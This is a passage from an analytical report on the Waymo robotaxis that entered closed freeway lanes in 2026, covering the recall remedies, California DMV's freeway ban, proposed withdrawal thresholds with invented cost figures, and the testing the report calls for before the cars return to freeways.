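Waymo's filing of 17 June with NHTSA described the remedy only in general terms, as software improvements and additional operational protocols. The July version is more specific, and a reviewer can match its parts to the failures:

| Part of the remedy | Problem it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Cars that did not know they were entering one | Little help if the car recognises the zone and enters anyway |
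| More appropriate priority for construction zones over other hazards | Cars that drove between cones to avoid something else | The car still needs a safe response to the other hazard |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone | Harm after a wrong entry | Depends on detection, and traffic behind may be faster |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Police trying to stop or redirect a car | May not apply on an open stretch of road |
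| Better identification of planned construction zones | The Phoenix entries | Misses closures that nobody announced |
| More remote assistance after an entry | Getting the car out again | Too slow to prevent the entry |

The remedy was reasonable in principle because it addressed both stated causes and both groups of incidents. However, three of its parts depend on the car detecting at least a possible construction zone, so one recognition failure can disable all three.

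Remote help is also much less effective on a freeway. Andrew Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, argued in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at that speed travels more than 300 metres while waiting. The advice would be much more useful if the car slowed down first.

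### The entries resume

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company changed its operating scope so that its cars would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had marked off with cones, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

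It is hard to say from public information why the problem returned. Waymo had expanded its California service area in August and added Austin's freeways in September, so its cars may have met more closures. In that case, the June remedy may have reduced the chance of a car entering each closure, but not by enough. Settling this would require the number of closures the cars passed, which Waymo has not published. Either way, a developer should avoid widening a service while it is still finding out whether a remedy works.

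The California DMV cited two incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The more likely date is 9 November, because the recall chronology lists an entry by three cars that day. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, dates a construction-zone entry to 5 November, which may have been a separate incident.

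The other incident took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, during a traffic break. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic while crews ahead clear debris or a crash. Hogan explained in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a car that gets past may reach people who believe the road is closed. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Software that treats the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle would tend to pass it, so this may be another case of an ordinary response overriding an unusual one.

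Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police directing traffic by hand. The second follows a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished the software update for hand signals on 6 November.

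### California's order

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order restricts both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It became public on 17 November, when Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. A software fault can affect cars in every state, so a company in this position should withdraw everywhere on the same day unless it can show that the fault depends on local conditions.

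The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a spokesman told KQED the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the entries of 18 May. The recurrence is the strongest part of the DMV's case, because a repeat after a recall shows not only that the vehicle has a defect but also that the company's own method of confirming a repair did not work.

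Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It later said the same of all the closed-lane events in the November recall. The Los Angeles Times also found in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* that Waymo's overall crash rate per million miles was falling, which supports the company's case.

But eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a work zone is safe. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the chance of a collision per entry could plausibly be as high as about 24 percent, since at that rate all eleven entries would avoid a collision about 5 percent of the time (0.76<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.05).

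The true chance is probably far lower, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding objects they can see, but eleven cases that ended well through luck or good handling cannot establish that. The people at risk are on foot beside fast traffic. The overall crash rate does not help much either, because almost all the data behind it come from other roads.

California could respond this narrowly because of its April 2026 rules. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. The new rules let it restrict part of a service, for example by location, speed or weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight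 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November, Waymo lost access to freeways but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

Targeted powers make it easier for a regulator to act earlier and on weaker evidence. They also make it easier to leave a troubled service running if each restriction deals only with the latest incident. A regulator should ask whether the same weakness could cause harm outside the restricted conditions. Waymo's cars, for example, also encounter lane closures and police officers on city streets, although at lower speeds.

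### Signs to watch for

A car may not recognise that a lane is closed, so the operator cannot rely on it to report entering one. The operator needs independent checks, such as comparing each car's path with the road authority's list of closures, reviewing video from places where cones appeared, and reading complaints from riders and police. Slade noticed the signs and lights while the car was speeding up.

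California's new reporting rules would capture few entries into closed lanes. Companies must report collisions, system failures, total mileage and immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane that require somebody to retrieve or drive the car. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher. A car can drive through a work zone at speed and leave at the other end without triggering any of these reports. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. Regulators could close much of the gap by requiring companies to report every entry into a closed lane.

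The 13 entries in the spring chronology were also clustered on three days, probably because cars with the same software took similar routes past the same closures. If all the cars on a given day entered the same closure, keeping the fleet off that stretch after the first entry could have prevented up to ten of the 13. A fleet operator can do this within minutes if somebody notices the first entry.

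### When to withdraw

Withdrawal has safety costs of its own, because riders still travel. An operator can compare them with the hazard. Suppose that for every million miles of freeway trips it cancels, half the riders stay with the robotaxi on surface streets, where their trips are 20 percent longer, and half ride with human drivers on the freeway. All the figures are invented, and the first row leaves out the danger from closed lanes:

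| Travel | Miles | Harm per million miles | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi on the freeway, before withdrawal | 1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Robotaxi on surface streets, after withdrawal | 0.6 million | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Human drivers on the freeway, after withdrawal | 0.5 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Withdrawing the freeway service raises ordinary harm from $100,000 to $190,000 per million miles, so it reduces total harm only if entries into closed lanes add more than $90,000 per million miles. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of a $5 million collision, it adds $50,000 of expected harm, and the operator should withdraw the service when entries exceed about 1.8 per million miles. After eleven entries without a collision, a chance as high as 24 percent is still plausible, which would lower the threshold to about one entry per 13 million miles.

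The result depends mostly on how dangerous an entry is, which is what the operator knows least about. Until the operator has better evidence, a low threshold is easier to defend, especially because the harm would fall on outsiders.

Thresholds are most useful if the company sets them before release, when nobody has to defend a service that is already earning money. The hypothetical operator could adopt these rules for closed lanes (again invented):

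| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One car enters a closed lane | Keep the fleet off that stretch within ten minutes and review the event the same day |
| Cars enter closed lanes at two sites within a month | Stay off freeways during the hours when crews usually work |
| A car enters a closed lane after a remedy for the same fault | Leave all freeways until the vehicles pass the tests for return |
| A car strikes a worker, or makes one jump clear | Leave all freeways at once and tell every regulator concerned |

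Under the third rule, Waymo would have left the freeways after the first of the autumn entries and probably avoided the other ten. A pause of a few days to establish the cause would disrupt service little. A company could fairly object to a permanent withdrawal, since a single recurrence may have a new cause and a fleet that withdraws every time will be unreliable. Narrower limits are worth trying only where the operator can predict the hazard well. Waymo tried a narrower limit on 6 November, and it failed within three days.

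### What should allow a return

The DMV says its restrictions will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Under the April rules, a company can apply for relief by submitting data on how it has fixed the deficiencies. Neither the DMV's condition nor the rules set a numerical threshold. The DMV can therefore judge the evidence as a whole, but Waymo has little way of knowing how much is enough, and the public cannot check whether the DMV's standard was high.

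The fix for closed lanes was still unfinished on 30 November, according to Rivers, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. A week earlier, Hawkins had told KJZZ that Waymo had already sent its fleet a software update for these problems, which might allow a quick return. The completed update was for hand signals at intersections, so he was probably too optimistic.

New software and a few weeks without incident are not enough to justify resuming freeway service. Engineers should first replay the recorded entries in simulation and confirm that the old software repeats the mistake and the new software avoids it. If the old software does not repeat it, they have not reproduced the cause. They should then vary the cone spacing, lighting and surrounding traffic, and recreate the conflict on a closed course, with an obstacle in the open lane and a gap in the cones beside it that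 the vehicle could drive through.

Supervised driving past real closures can then measure how often the cars still fail. By the 3/n rule used for flooded dips, 3,000 varied closures without a wrong choice would show that the chance of a car entering one is below one in 1,000. Closures are easier to find than floods because road authorities announce many of them. If 20 test cars each passed ten closures a night, they would need 15 nights. Engineers should count every entry that a specialist at the wheel prevents. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with specialists. The Californian order covers only the driverless permits, so it seems to allow such tests there, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions them only outside the state.

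After that, the operator can return in stages, starting with a few cars in one region and then adding more cars, longer hours and public riders. Each stage should end after a set number of closures, and new cities should wait until the last stage is complete. The operator should also agree in advance to withdraw again if the fault recurs. A completed update does not prove that a fault is fixed. In November NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had failed, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

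### What withdrawal costs

Withdrawal affects riders first, making their trips longer and possibly more expensive. An airport trip might take 15 minutes by freeway (15 miles at 60 mph) but about 43 minutes on surface streets (18 miles at 25 mph). The car is also busy nearly three times as long, so the fleet carries fewer people, and some riders will switch to Uber or Lyft. Because Waymo used freeways only where they were clearly faster, withdrawal affects the trips that benefited most from them.

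Waymo also loses driverless experience on freeways and has to pay specialists to replace some of it. Hawkins thought that damage to the company's reputation with regulators could threaten its plans for London and Japan.

A developer should include the expected cost of a withdrawal when it decides how much to test before release. For example, if a withdrawal would cost $500,000 a week for ten weeks and had a 30 percent chance of happening (invented figures), the expected loss would be $1.5 million, not counting any harm to people. Fifteen nights of supervised driving past lane closures would almost certainly cost less.
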